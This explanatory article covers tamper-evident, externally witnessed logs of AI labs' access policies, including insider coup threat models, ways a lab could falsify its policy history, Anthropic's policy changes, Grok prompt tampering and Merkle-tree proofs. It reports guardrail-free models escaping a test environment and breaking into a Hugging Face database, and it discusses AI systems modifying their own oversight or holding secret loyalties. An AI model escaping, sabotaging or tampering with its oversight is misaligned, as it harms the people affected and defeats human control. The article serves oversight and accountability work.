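# Tamper-evident, externally witnessed histories of AI labs' access policies

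## What is an access policy at an AI lab, and how could its history be falsified?

An AI lab's access policy is the set of rules, exceptions and membership lists that determine who may use, change or copy the lab's models, and on what conditions. The policy changes often as people join and leave projects, new models arrive, and someone needs an exception for a week. A tamper-evident history of the policy is a record that nobody can alter without leaving a mismatch that others can find. It is externally witnessed when parties outside the lab keep signed summaries of it in places the lab's staff cannot access. The technique comes from web security, where it is used to monitor the companies that issue websites' security certificates.

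A tamper-evident history is weaker than a tamper-proof one. The lab can still rewrite it, but can no longer count on doing so unnoticed. A board member, a regulator or a court might one day use the history to establish what the rule was on a given date and who could do what under it, though not whether the rule was wise.

### What the policy governs

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies the files that hold them has the model. So an access policy has to specify who may read, copy or overwrite those files.

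It must also specify who may use models that have not been released to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the few known cases, such as GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. The gap between internal and public models may have widened since. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying a report by Axios, describes the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic as far more capable than the public ones.

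Some internal models also lack safeguards. Researchers use "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. In July 2026, guardrail-free versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and of a stronger unreleased model escaped from a test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. OpenAI reported this as misbehaviour by the models, but a person with access to them could deliberately direct them at a target.

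An access policy also includes rules about supervision: who may switch off the monitoring of a model's use, who may grant an exception, and how many people must agree to it. These rules deserve the most attention because they determine whether anyone else would find out what happens under the other rules. They increasingly apply to software as well as staff. The Apollo primer warns that AI systems inside a lab may have permission to read and modify their own weights or the mechanisms meant to oversee them.

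An access policy is usually spread across written rules, policy code, cloud permissions and membership lists. A written rule might require two people to approve any use of an unreleased model. Policy code is a machine-readable version of the rules that a program evaluates for each request, and cloud permissions are the settings that let a given account open a given storage folder. Membership lists determine who is included. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes "information tenting" at OpenAI in 2025, under which only staff whom the company has formally "read in" to a project may access or discuss it. Lists can also include outside organisations. Under a programme called Glasswing, Anthropic strengthened the defences of selected organisations before deploying a model with much better hacking abilities. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*,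 a forum post, objects that this leaves a few private actors deciding who gets to prepare.

The parts can conflict. A written rule may require two approvers while the policy code checks for only one. One approval is then enough, because the enforcement point (the software that allows or refuses each request) applies the code, not the written rule. A policy version therefore has to mean the complete state of all the parts between one change and the next, since a history of the written rule alone would miss most of what matters.

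### Why an insider might want to falsify it

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of the motive. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or talk. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work instead. *AI-Enabled Coups* names three dangers: AI workforces loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people gaining exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

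Access policy most directly affects exclusive access. As models become more dangerous, labs will sensibly let fewer people use them. But the restrictions may not apply to the chief executive, who could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability. Employees would find that hard to stop. Even brief access could have lasting effects, because once one generation of internal systems is secretly loyal to someone, that person can direct it to build the same loyalty into the next.

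This hypothetical scenario requires AI systems well beyond those of April 2025, when Forethought's report appeared. It does not require a committed plotter, though. The report suggests that many would-be usurpers are opportunists, and it describes a leader who considers a coup only after a helpful-only model points out that seizing power would serve his aims.

Forethought recommends that labs log what their staff do with AI systems and review the logs, together with each user's role and duties, for signs of tampering. It says labs should either put models without guardrails behind interfaces that record every use, require several people's permission to use them, or not train them at all. In its view, the security measures have to hold against even the most senior executives. Forethought also recommends telling trusted outsiders who is using the systems, for what, and with how much computing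 power, and giving the public a redacted version.

The report acknowledges two weaknesses in its own advice. Internal company policies are "easier to establish, but also easier to remove" than laws. Logs also create legal risk because a court may subpoena them, so a lab can have an ordinary reason for keeping few.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that senior leaders can often override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that follows. They call for tamper-proof logging, approval by several parties before a model goes into production, and records of who approved it. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a forum post, says labs should at minimum log all internal use of their frontier models and analyse it afterwards. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes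 that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

Most of these proposals concern logs of use. Such a log can show that an executive ran a certain model on a certain night, but whether the executive was allowed to depends on the rule in force at the time. If somebody can rewrite that rule later, the log proves little about whether the use was allowed. The problem is worse when the rule itself permits unmonitored use, because then no log of use exists and the record of the rule may be the only evidence that anything unusual happened.

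A leader powerful enough to falsify the record can sometimes change the rule openly instead. Falsification is still attractive because an open change gives the board, the staff and the government a chance to resist. Forethought is optimistic partly because removing transparency hurts other powerful actors, who can push back.

### Why ordinary records do not settle the matter

Organisations need administrators who can grant permissions, correct mistakes and restore systems from backup. At many organisations, these administrators also run the servers that hold the record of what they did. An executive without an administrator's account can still get the record changed if an administrator follows their instructions.

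In a shared document with a version history, an ordinary editor usually cannot alter past revisions. But the owner can copy the current text into a new file with an empty history, delete the old file, and direct everyone to the new one.

Git, the software most programmers use to keep successive versions of their code, is considerably better. It computes each saved change's identifier from the change's content and the previous change's identifier, so an edit to an old entry alters every identifier after it. Anyone who has kept a recent identifier can detect the edit. But whoever controls the central server can replace the whole history with a rewritten one, and people who download it afterwards will see nothing odd. Older copies survive on employees' laptops, but the lab controls those too. A mismatch does not prove much by itself, because teams also rewrite git histories for innocent reasons,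 such as removing a password that somebody saved by mistake. Git's dates are even weaker evidence, because they come from the clock of the computer where the author saved the change, and the author can set them by hand.

An internal audit log lists events, such as one account granting a permission to another. Its administrators can often shorten how long the system keeps entries, or stop collecting some kinds. Some cloud providers sell write-once storage, in which even the customer's top administrator cannot delete a file before a fixed date. This protects against deletion, but it does not ensure that the lab recorded everything or stop it from keeping a second, cleaner log for visitors. Reconstructing a rule from events is also unreliable, because the reader has to replay every grant and removal since the beginning, and one missing event makes the result wrong.

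Companies normally deal with this sort of problem through internal audit, a department that checks whether other departments follow their procedures. Internal audit is scarce among AI developers, at least judging by their published safety commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the commitments of twelve companies. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. More internal audit would be of limited help because, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out, internal auditors are not independent and depend on the goodwill of the company they audit.

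### Seven versions and five falsifications

Suppose a lab's access policy has gone through seven versions. Under versions 1 to 3, any use of an unreleased model needs two approvers, and the lab monitors all use. Version 4, of 3 March, gives three executives unmonitored use of the model and drops the second approver. Version 5, of 5 March, restores the old rule. Version 6 makes an unrelated change in April. Version 7, written in June, lets the chief executive waive monitoring in an emergency. Later in June, a board member asks who could use the model on 4 March, and under what rule.

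There may be an innocent explanation for version 4. The executives may have been dealing with a security emergency. But suppose that the lab would rather not explain. It has five ways to give a false answer:

1. *Rewriting.* The lab edits version 4 so that it requires monitoring and two approvers after all. The number and the date stay the same.
2. *Deleting.* The lab removes version 4 and renumbers what follows. A careful forger would remove version 5 too, since a version that restores a rule nobody had changed looks strange.
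3. *Backdating.* The lab gives version 7 the date of 1 March and moves it up the order, so that the executives' access appears to rest on an emergency rule that already existed.
4. *Applying a rule that was never recorded.* Version 4 never enters the history. On 3 March an administrator changes the cloud permissions directly, and on 5 March changes them back.
5. *Showing different histories to different people.* The lab keeps two complete records. The enforcement point works from the one that includes version 4, and the board member receives the one that does not.

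Rewriting, deleting and backdating are retroactive changes. In each case a true record existed for a while, and somebody may have kept a copy or summary of it. An unrecorded rule, or hidden change, is harder to expose because no true record ever existed to compare with the false one. In the two-record trick, called a split view in the technical literature, each history can look flawless when read alone, so readers can detect the fraud only if two of them compare what they received.

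### Hashes and digital signatures

The defences against these falsifications use two standard cryptographic tools. One is the hash, a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of data. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing "two approvers" to "one approver" in a policy produces a hash that bears no resemblance to the old one.

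Security depends on how hard it is to find two texts with the same hash. Finding a different text that matches an existing SHA-256 hash would take about 2^256 attempts, a number with 78 digits. A lab has an easier option because it writes the policy itself. It could draft a strict version and a permissive version in advance, then vary the spacing and wording of both until a strict text and a permissive text shared a hash. That would take about 2^128 attempts, which is still far beyond any existing computer.

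A digital signature ties a text to its signer. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software produces the signature from the private key and the text's hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed that exact text, because the check fails if even one character changes.

Hashes and signatures are not enough if the lab keeps everything itself. If version 4 and its hash are on the same server, the lab can replace both. If the lab holds its own signing key, it can sign the rewritten version in June and date it 3 March. The signature will still pass every check, because a signature does not prove when it was made.

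It helps to store a policy's fingerprint, or hash, where the lab cannot change it. Forethought suggests a similar precaution for model weights, which is to hash them immediately after training, save the hash in several safe places, and check regularly that the weights still match it. The same precaution works for access policies. If a university had received the hash of version 4 on 3 March, the rewritten text would not match it in June, and the university would not have needed to read the policy. Sending a hash for every version becomes cumbersome as versions accumulate, but a tree of hashes can condense the whole history into a single hash. If the lab signs two conflicting histories, the people holding them can find the conflict by comparing them, and the lab cannot then plausibly disown either one.

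## Can outsiders check how AI labs' rules have changed today?

Outsiders can check changes to AI labs' published rules by comparing documents, but they can check very little about the internal rules that determine which employees may use an unreleased model or copy its weights.

The published rules include safety frameworks, which describe the dangers companies test their models for and the precautions they take. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Companies also publish usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model. Some publish their system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Anyone can save a copy of these texts, so if a company secretly rewrites one, someone who kept the original could reveal the change.

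Outsiders can rarely read a lab's internal access policy. A safety framework may summarise it in a few sentences, but the policy code, cloud permissions and membership lists stay inside the company. Much of what the public knows about these policies comes from press reports, such as those on information tenting at OpenAI.

### Anthropic's history of its own framework

Anthropic keeps an unusually detailed public history of its framework. One web page (Anthropic, 2026) lists the versions since September 2023 with their effective dates and includes dated notes on most changes. For some versions, it also links to a redline, a copy with additions and deletions marked. The policy document contains a separate changelog.

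One entry covers a change on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protections it then required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning that Anthropic did not promise to stop them from stealing a model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excludes all sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have standing access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access.

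Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. It expected the weapons risk to come from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal a model. For the risk from AI systems that automate research, it was more concerned about sabotage by the systems.

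Anthropic announced the change in a note on the web page, describing it as a minor revision to a footnote. Critics drew attention to it about nine days later, just after Anthropic said it was applying ASL-3 protections to a new model. The timing made some suspect that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it could not meet the old one. But there could be an innocent explanation, such as the company having met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep. The version history cannot show which explanation is right because it records what the standard required, not what security Anthropic had in place.

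Anthropic's notes also omit some changes to the documents they describe. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had abandoned an early promise about ASL-4, the next level of protection. The journalist later clarified that a redline linked from the version page discussed the change, although the page itself did not highlight it. Similarly, Anthropic says in the changelog for version 2.1, from March 2025, that it has dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it develops models at the level below. Its note on the web page describes three other changes but not that one.

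### The rewrite of February 2026

The largest change came with version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the old policy, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates Anthropic's own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

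*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls version 3.0 the most significant update yet to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and notes that the old version included a commitment to pause. The new version promises a delay only in some circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite the same day in a post explaining its reasons. Finding out exactly what had changed took more work. The version page links redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. A complete rewrite would produce a messy redline, which may be why Anthropic left it out. The changelog entry for 3.0 is also one of the shortest, although 3.0 was the biggest change. It has two sentences, one of which refers readers to the post.

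In April 2026, Anthropic revised two passages of the new text that outside readers had found unclear. One set a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress, which could have meant progress in AI capabilities or in researchers' output. Anthropic said it meant capabilities. The changelog for that revision also lists a third change that the web page does not mention, to how the company uses internal feedback on its risk reports.

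Anthropic has also changed the rule in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* about announcing changes. In version 2.2, it promised to update the public policy before any change took effect. By version 3.4, from July 2026, it promises to publish "prior to or on its effective date". The practical effect is small, because readers lose only the guarantee of advance notice. But no changelog entry from 3.0 to 3.4 mentions this change, so readers who relied on the changelog would miss it.

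These omissions are not falsification. The old texts remain available for anyone to compare. But Anthropic hosts both the texts and the notes, and could replace an old file on its website. Readers would then need a copy from somewhere else.

### Copies kept by outsiders

A small correction to another Anthropic document shows why old copies are useful. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) is a public list of safety goals with target dates and a log of changes. In an entry dated 29 July 2026, Anthropic corrected a deadline from 15 September to 30 September, calling the earlier date a typo. The version online in June (Anthropic, 2026) supports this explanation, because it lists 15 September as the target but a May entry in its log already gives 30 September. If Anthropic had really moved the deadline in July and called the old date a typo, the June copy would have exposed this.

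Old wordings also let readers judge how a company describes its changes. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of superseded roadmap goals, contains two versions of a promise about Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In the first, Anthropic promised to update the public text within 90 days of relevant internal updates. From 10 July 2026, the 90 days started when Anthropic deployed a model trained on the updated text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the change also allows a longer delay, since months may pass between writing a new text and deploying a model trained on it.

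That archive belongs to Anthropic, but several outside groups keep their own. Open Terms Archive, a project that began inside the French foreign ministry, regularly downloads the terms of online services and stores each version in a public git repository. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, tracks and publicises changes to AI companies' policies. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves web pages of all kinds.

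These archives are informal witnesses because they keep copies of what a company published earlier, and the company cannot edit those copies. They are a good defence against rewriting and deletion, and a partial one against backdating. If an archive saved a page without a particular exception on 10 March, the company cannot easily claim that the exception had been there since 1 March.

Web archives can miss changes even to public pages. A rule that lasts two days may appear and disappear between an archive's visits. An archive also saves only what the company's server sends it, and the server could create a split view by recognising the archive's software and sending it a different page from the one ordinary visitors see.

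Above all, the archives cover only public pages, so they can miss changes made inside the company. The invented lab from the previous section could give three executives unmonitored use of a model from 3 to 5 March without changing any public page.

### Grok's unauthorised prompts

The best-known unauthorised change to an AI company's working instructions involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that also replies to posts on the social network X. According to the company's account, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, somebody modified the system prompt of the bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The bot then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa, according to The Decoder's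 *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

The change to Grok became known through its public replies, and xAI explained it afterwards. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had circumvented xAI's review process. xAI did not disclose who was responsible, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025).

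In a similar incident in February, Grok had briefly ignored sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An engineering lead at xAI blamed a rogue employee and said the company reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*.

After the May incident, xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to set up a team to watch for problems around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website that hosts git repositories, and promised a changelog there. Outsiders can keep copies, so the history of the published prompts is harder to rewrite unnoticed.

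Publishing a prompt does not prove that the chatbot is using it. Uploading a file to GitHub and loading instructions into Grok are separate steps, unless xAI has designed its system to accept only prompts from the public repository. An employee who could bypass review in May might also have bypassed publication. Users sometimes get a chatbot to output its prompt and compare the result with the published text, but this is a weak test because a model can reproduce its prompt inaccurately or not at all.

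The Grok incidents were also easier for outsiders to notice than a change to an internal access rule would be. The altered instructions affected what the bot told large numbers of people, and those people complained. If an executive gains unmonitored use of an unreleased model, the public sees no change that could prompt complaints.

### What Anthropic discloses about internal access

In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of security controls that it planned to introduce but said were not binding, which included limits on internal access to its models. No employee would have permanent, high-privilege access to model weights. Staff would instead get temporary access with the fewest permissions necessary, after justifying the request, getting another employee's approval and using a hardware authentication device.

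The same list includes a plan to define new production infrastructure in code and have the security team review changes to it. Companies usually store such code in a version-control system like git, so this would also leave a history of at least some permissions. The list does not mention giving outsiders a copy of that history.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also required a public Risk Report every three to six months. Each must describe noteworthy cases where the company's safeguards changed or departed from those in the previous report, even temporarily. One report's table of contents lists a section on access controls and another on changes to safeguards.

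This is the closest of Anthropic's disclosures to a public history of internal rules. Under the same requirement, the invented lab would have to report its two-day exception for three executives if it considered the exception noteworthy. A report only has to cover events up to 30 days before publication, so an exception made just after that cutoff could go unreported for about seven months, until the next report.

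The public version may also omit sensitive details, although Anthropic must disclose that it has made each redaction. In some circumstances it must give the nearly complete text to outside reviewers. It must also share the complete text with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it had to share that text with all staff who had regular clearance, but Anthropic said some information was too sensitive for a growing company to circulate so widely. The change may well be good security, but it leaves fewer people who could notice if somebody later altered the report.

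One of these reports has already corrected an earlier one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The later report also disclosed a separate incident in which contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and used models outside their assigned work. This exposed Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks without filters that block biological weapons requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip. The disclosure is to the company's credit, but it also suggests that a lab may not know who actually has access to its models, in which case its record of the official rules will not help much.

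Anthropic has since tightened its supervision. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the company's monitoring to most internal use of its frontier models as agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy addresses the separate problem of a senior executive deliberately obtaining an exception, but only in its recommendations for the whole industry. There, Anthropic says that sufficiently capable AI will probably require an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring to stop even the chief executive from circumventing it.

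### Central records and outside copies

Anthropic's roadmap also sets a more ambitious goal, called an "eyes on everything" state. The company aims to have comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027. It plans to use AI to search these records for security threats and concerning behaviour by human or AI insiders. The wording of this goal did not change between June and October 2026.

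Centralised records could make the history of internal access much easier to reconstruct, especially if they include every change to permissions. But they may also be easier to forge, because an administrator of the central store may be able to alter them in one place, while records scattered across many systems would all have to be altered consistently. Anthropic's public description of its goal to centralise records does not mention keeping copies or hashes outside the company.

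In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began cryptographically signing all of its internal token traffic, the stream of text fragments that its models process. This shows that a lab can sign internal data on a large scale, but it does not create a trustworthy history of access rules, because the signatures cover only the models' traffic.

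It is unclear whether any lab already deposits hashes of its internal rules with an outside party, because a lab could do so under a confidentiality agreement without disclosing it publicly. The hashes would be useful to the outside party but would not reassure a regulator or court that did not know they existed.

### Legal duties to publish changes

Several American states now require AI companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027,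 also requires large developers to publish their safety practices.

SB 53 makes it harder to change a public framework quietly, but labs have 30 days to publish a change, so a new rule can be in force for weeks before the public sees it. Where SB 53's requirements differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it handles them in separate compliance frameworks, so the history of the better-known policy may not include every change that matters legally.

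The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in one respect. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to keep a changelog of their framework, with version numbers and dates, and to send the framework and its updates to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for AI. The company cannot alter the regulator's copies, so the regulator is a kind of witness to the framework's history.

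None of this requires labs to publish every version of an internal access policy. Suppose the invented lab promises "appropriate controls" on the use of unreleased models in its framework. It could give three executives unmonitored access without changing a word of the framework, so it would have no amendment to publish. If the lab had instead promised that two people would approve every use, the exception would break that promise, and the lab could face a penalty under SB 53. But somebody would first have to find out about the exception, and the evidence would be in records that the lab controls.

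## How does a Merkle-tree log show that an old version was altered or removed?

A Merkle-tree log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. If the lab alters or removes an old entry, the root changes. An outsider who kept an earlier root can ask the lab to prove that its current log still contains everything the earlier one did. The lab can always produce this proof, which consists of a few hashes, unless it has altered or removed one of those earlier entries.

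### From linked timestamps to public logs

The technique began as a way of dating documents. Scientists had long recorded ideas in notebooks with numbered, sewn-in pages because tampering with the pages leaves marks, but a digital file can be changed without leaving any. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed a service that would issue a signed, numbered certificate for the hash of each document. Each certificate would include details of the one before it, so to backdate a document the service would have to insert its certificate into a sequence that other customers already held. Haber and Stornetta assumed that the service might be dishonest, but thought it could cheat only by fabricating a chain of certificates so long that a sceptic would give up before reaching the end.

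Following a long chain of hashes is slow, so Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, replaced the chain with a tree of hashes, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had earlier used for a directory of public keys. They suggested printing each day's root in a newspaper, since libraries in many places keep copies. They also imagined a company that links its own accounting records and sends the final hash for each period to an outside service. An AI lab could do the same with its access policy.

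*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) addresses the harder problem of an untrusted operator who writes, signs and keeps adding to the log. It focuses on insiders with high-level access who can subvert the logging system. An untrusted operator could sign one root in March and an incompatible one in June. The paper's "history tree" lets an honest operator prove that the June log contains the March log unchanged, without sending the whole log.

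In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, one of the companies whose certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. They issued 531 fraudulent certificates for 344 domain names and went undetected for more than a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, which summarises the investigators' interim report. The attack appeared to have compromised some 300,000 Gmail accounts, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities, according to *Operation Black Tulip* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the company went bankrupt. The intruders had also altered log files to cover their tracks, SecurityWeek reported, and the investigators thought other rogue certificates might still exist.

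Two years later, Google engineers Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) published *Certificate Transparency*, a specification for public, append-only logs that did not depend on the honesty of whoever ran them. Website owners could search these logs for wrongly issued certificates. The engineers expected browsers eventually to reject any certificate missing from the logs, which would force certificate authorities to use them. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) revised the specification in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, adding step-by-step procedures for checking the proofs and noting that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. In *Merkle Tree Certificates*, Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) propose building the logging into the certificates themselves.

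### Building the tree from seven policy versions

Suppose the invented lab enters each of its seven policy versions in a transparency log, an append-only list whose operator can prove to others that earlier entries are unchanged. Version 4 is awkward for the lab because it gave three executives unmonitored use of an unreleased model from 3 to 5 March. Each entry is a file recording one version, and the mathematics is the same whatever the file contains.

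The tree follows the rules of Certificate Transparency, which are the same in both specifications. *H* stands for SHA-256, the hash method introduced earlier, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The lab first computes a leaf hash for each entry. The leaf hash of version 4 is:

`L4 = H(0x00 || entry 4)`

Here 0x00 is a single byte with the value zero. The lab then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes the result, this time starting with a byte of value one:

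```
N12   = H(0x01 || L1 || L2)
N34   = H(0x01 || L3 || L4)
N56   = H(0x01 || L5 || L6)
N1234 = H(0x01 || N12 || N34)
N567  = H(0x01 || N56 || L7)
R7    = H(0x01 || N1234 || N567)
```

R7 is the root of the seven-entry log. The digits in the other names show which versions each hash covers:

```
                    R7
               /          \
          N1234            N567
         /     \          /    \
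      N12      N34      N56     L7
      /  \     /  \     /  \
     L1  L2   L3  L4   L5  L6
```

Seven entries do not divide evenly into pairs, so the specification has a rule for splitting them. The left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the number of entries, here four, and the right branch takes the remaining three. The same rule splits those three into two and one. The number of entries therefore determines the shape of the tree, and nobody can rearrange the branches to make a false log fit.

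The two prefixes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. Without them, N34 would be the hash of 64 bytes, L3 followed by L4, and a dishonest lab could claim that those 64 bytes were an entry. The lab's first four versions would then have the same root as a log with only two entries, each a string of apparently random bytes. Nobody would mistake such a string for an access rule, but one root would correspond to two different histories. With the prefixes, the data behind a leaf hash always starts with zero and the data behind a node hash always starts with one, so the same data can't be used for both.

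After adding an entry, the lab signs a checkpoint containing the log's size and root. In Certificate Transparency, the checkpoint is called a "signed tree head" and also includes the time. The lab's checkpoint for 3 March contains a size of four and R4, the root of the first four versions.

### Proving that version 4 is in the log

In June, a board member receives the text of version 4 and the checkpoint for all seven versions. To show that this text is in the log, the lab sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: L3, N12 and N567. The board member's software then does the following:

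1. It hashes the text of version 4 with the prefix 0x00 to get L4.
2. It combines L3 from the proof with L4 to get N34.
3. It combines N12 from the proof with N34 to get N1234.
4. It combines N1234 with N567 from the proof to get a root, and compares this with R7 in the checkpoint.

If the roots match, the text is the fourth entry in the log that the checkpoint summarises. The proof establishes the position as well as the text, because the position determines whether each hash from the proof goes on the left or the right. The board member can check this without the text of any other version.

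The lab might try to keep the same checkpoint while doctoring version 4 and altering the hashes in the proof to compensate. But the software's last step must still produce R7, and the only known inputs that produce it are N1234 and N567. Likewise, the only known inputs that produce N1234 are N12 and N34, and so on down to the original text. A successful forgery would therefore require two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, which nobody knows how to find.

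But an inclusion proof applies to only one checkpoint. If the lab rewrote version 4 before it signed the June checkpoint, the rewritten text would have a valid proof. Somebody has to compare the June checkpoint with an older one to detect the rewrite.

### Proving that the first four versions are unchanged

Suppose a university received the checkpoint for the first four versions on 3 March and kept it. In June it receives the checkpoint for seven versions and asks for a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the later log contains the earlier one unchanged.

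In this case the proof needs only one hash. The first four versions fill the left branch of the seven-version tree, so the university's old root, R4, should be the same as N1234. The lab sends N567, which covers the three new versions, and the university checks that:

`R7 = H(0x01 || R4 || N567)`

Suppose that in June the lab changes version 4 to require monitoring and two approvers. The altered text has a different leaf hash, which changes N34, N1234 and the root. The lab signs the new root. When the university combines its saved R4 with the lab's N567, it gets the original R7, which doesn't match the root in the new checkpoint. The lab could send a different value in place of N567, but finding one that works would again mean finding two inputs with the same hash.

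Removing versions fails in the same way. If the lab drops versions 4 and 5 and renumbers the rest, the first four entries become the old versions 1, 2, 3 and 6, whose root is not R4. The log also shrinks from seven entries to five, which would be obvious to anyone with a checkpoint for six or seven entries.

A failed check does not reveal which version the lab changed, because the university has a single hash for all four and cannot recover their text from it. To demonstrate the fraud to others, the university would need some of the entries. For example, if the lab shows its current log to a court, the court can compute the root of the first four entries and compare it with the root that the lab signed in March. An employee who had saved the original version 4, along with L3 and N12, could also prove what that version said, because those two hashes are its inclusion proof for the March checkpoint.

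### When the old log had three versions

The proof needs only one hash because four is a power of two, so the old tree is a complete branch of the new one. Other sizes need more hashes, as in Crosby and Wallach's example of a log that grows from three entries to seven.

When the invented lab had only three versions, its root was:

`R3 = H(0x01 || N12 || L3)`

This hash is not in the seven-version tree, because that tree pairs L3 with L4. The lab therefore has to send the components of the old root separately, along with the new hashes needed to compute the new root. The proof consists of L3, L4, N12 and N567, and the university uses it twice.

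First, it combines N12 and L3 and checks that the result matches the R3 it saved. Then it combines L3 with L4 to get N34, N12 with N34 to get N1234, and N1234 with N567 to get R7. If both results match their checkpoints, the first three versions are identical in the two logs, because both calculations use the same N12 and L3.

A university that had only the three-version checkpoint could not detect the change to version 4. The lab could rewrite that version, compute a new L4 and send a valid proof, because R3 covers only versions 1 to 3. To protect version 4, an outsider must receive a checkpoint covering it before the lab rewrites it. This could be the checkpoint from 3 March or a later one, such as the April checkpoint for version 6, provided that version 4 was still intact when the lab signed it.

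### Proof length, hash chains and git

Doubling the number of versions adds at most one hash to the longest proof. In a log of *n* versions, an inclusion proof needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, and a consistency proof needs at most one more than that. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes.

| Versions in the log | Longest inclusion proof | Longest consistency proof |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 hashes (96 bytes) | 4 hashes (128 bytes) |
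| 1,000 | 10 hashes (320 bytes) | 11 hashes (352 bytes) |
| 1,000,000 | 20 hashes (640 bytes) | 21 hashes (672 bytes) |

A lab that changed its policy 20 times a day would take about 137 years to reach a million versions.

In a plain hash chain, which is simpler than a tree, the lab hashes each new entry together with the previous hash, so the latest hash depends on every entry before it. A chain exposes tampering just as well as a tree if an outsider keeps one of the hashes. But to check that the chain has only grown since they saved that hash, the outsider has to process every entry added after it. Crosby and Wallach calculated that proving the presence of one randomly chosen event in a chain of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data. Their tree needed about 3 kilobytes for the same proof.

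The saving may not matter much for an access policy. Crosby and Wallach accept that chains are feasible when events are few, and the hashes for a thousand policy versions would take only 32 kilobytes. A better reason for a lab to choose a tree is that free software for running, checking and witnessing such logs already exists.

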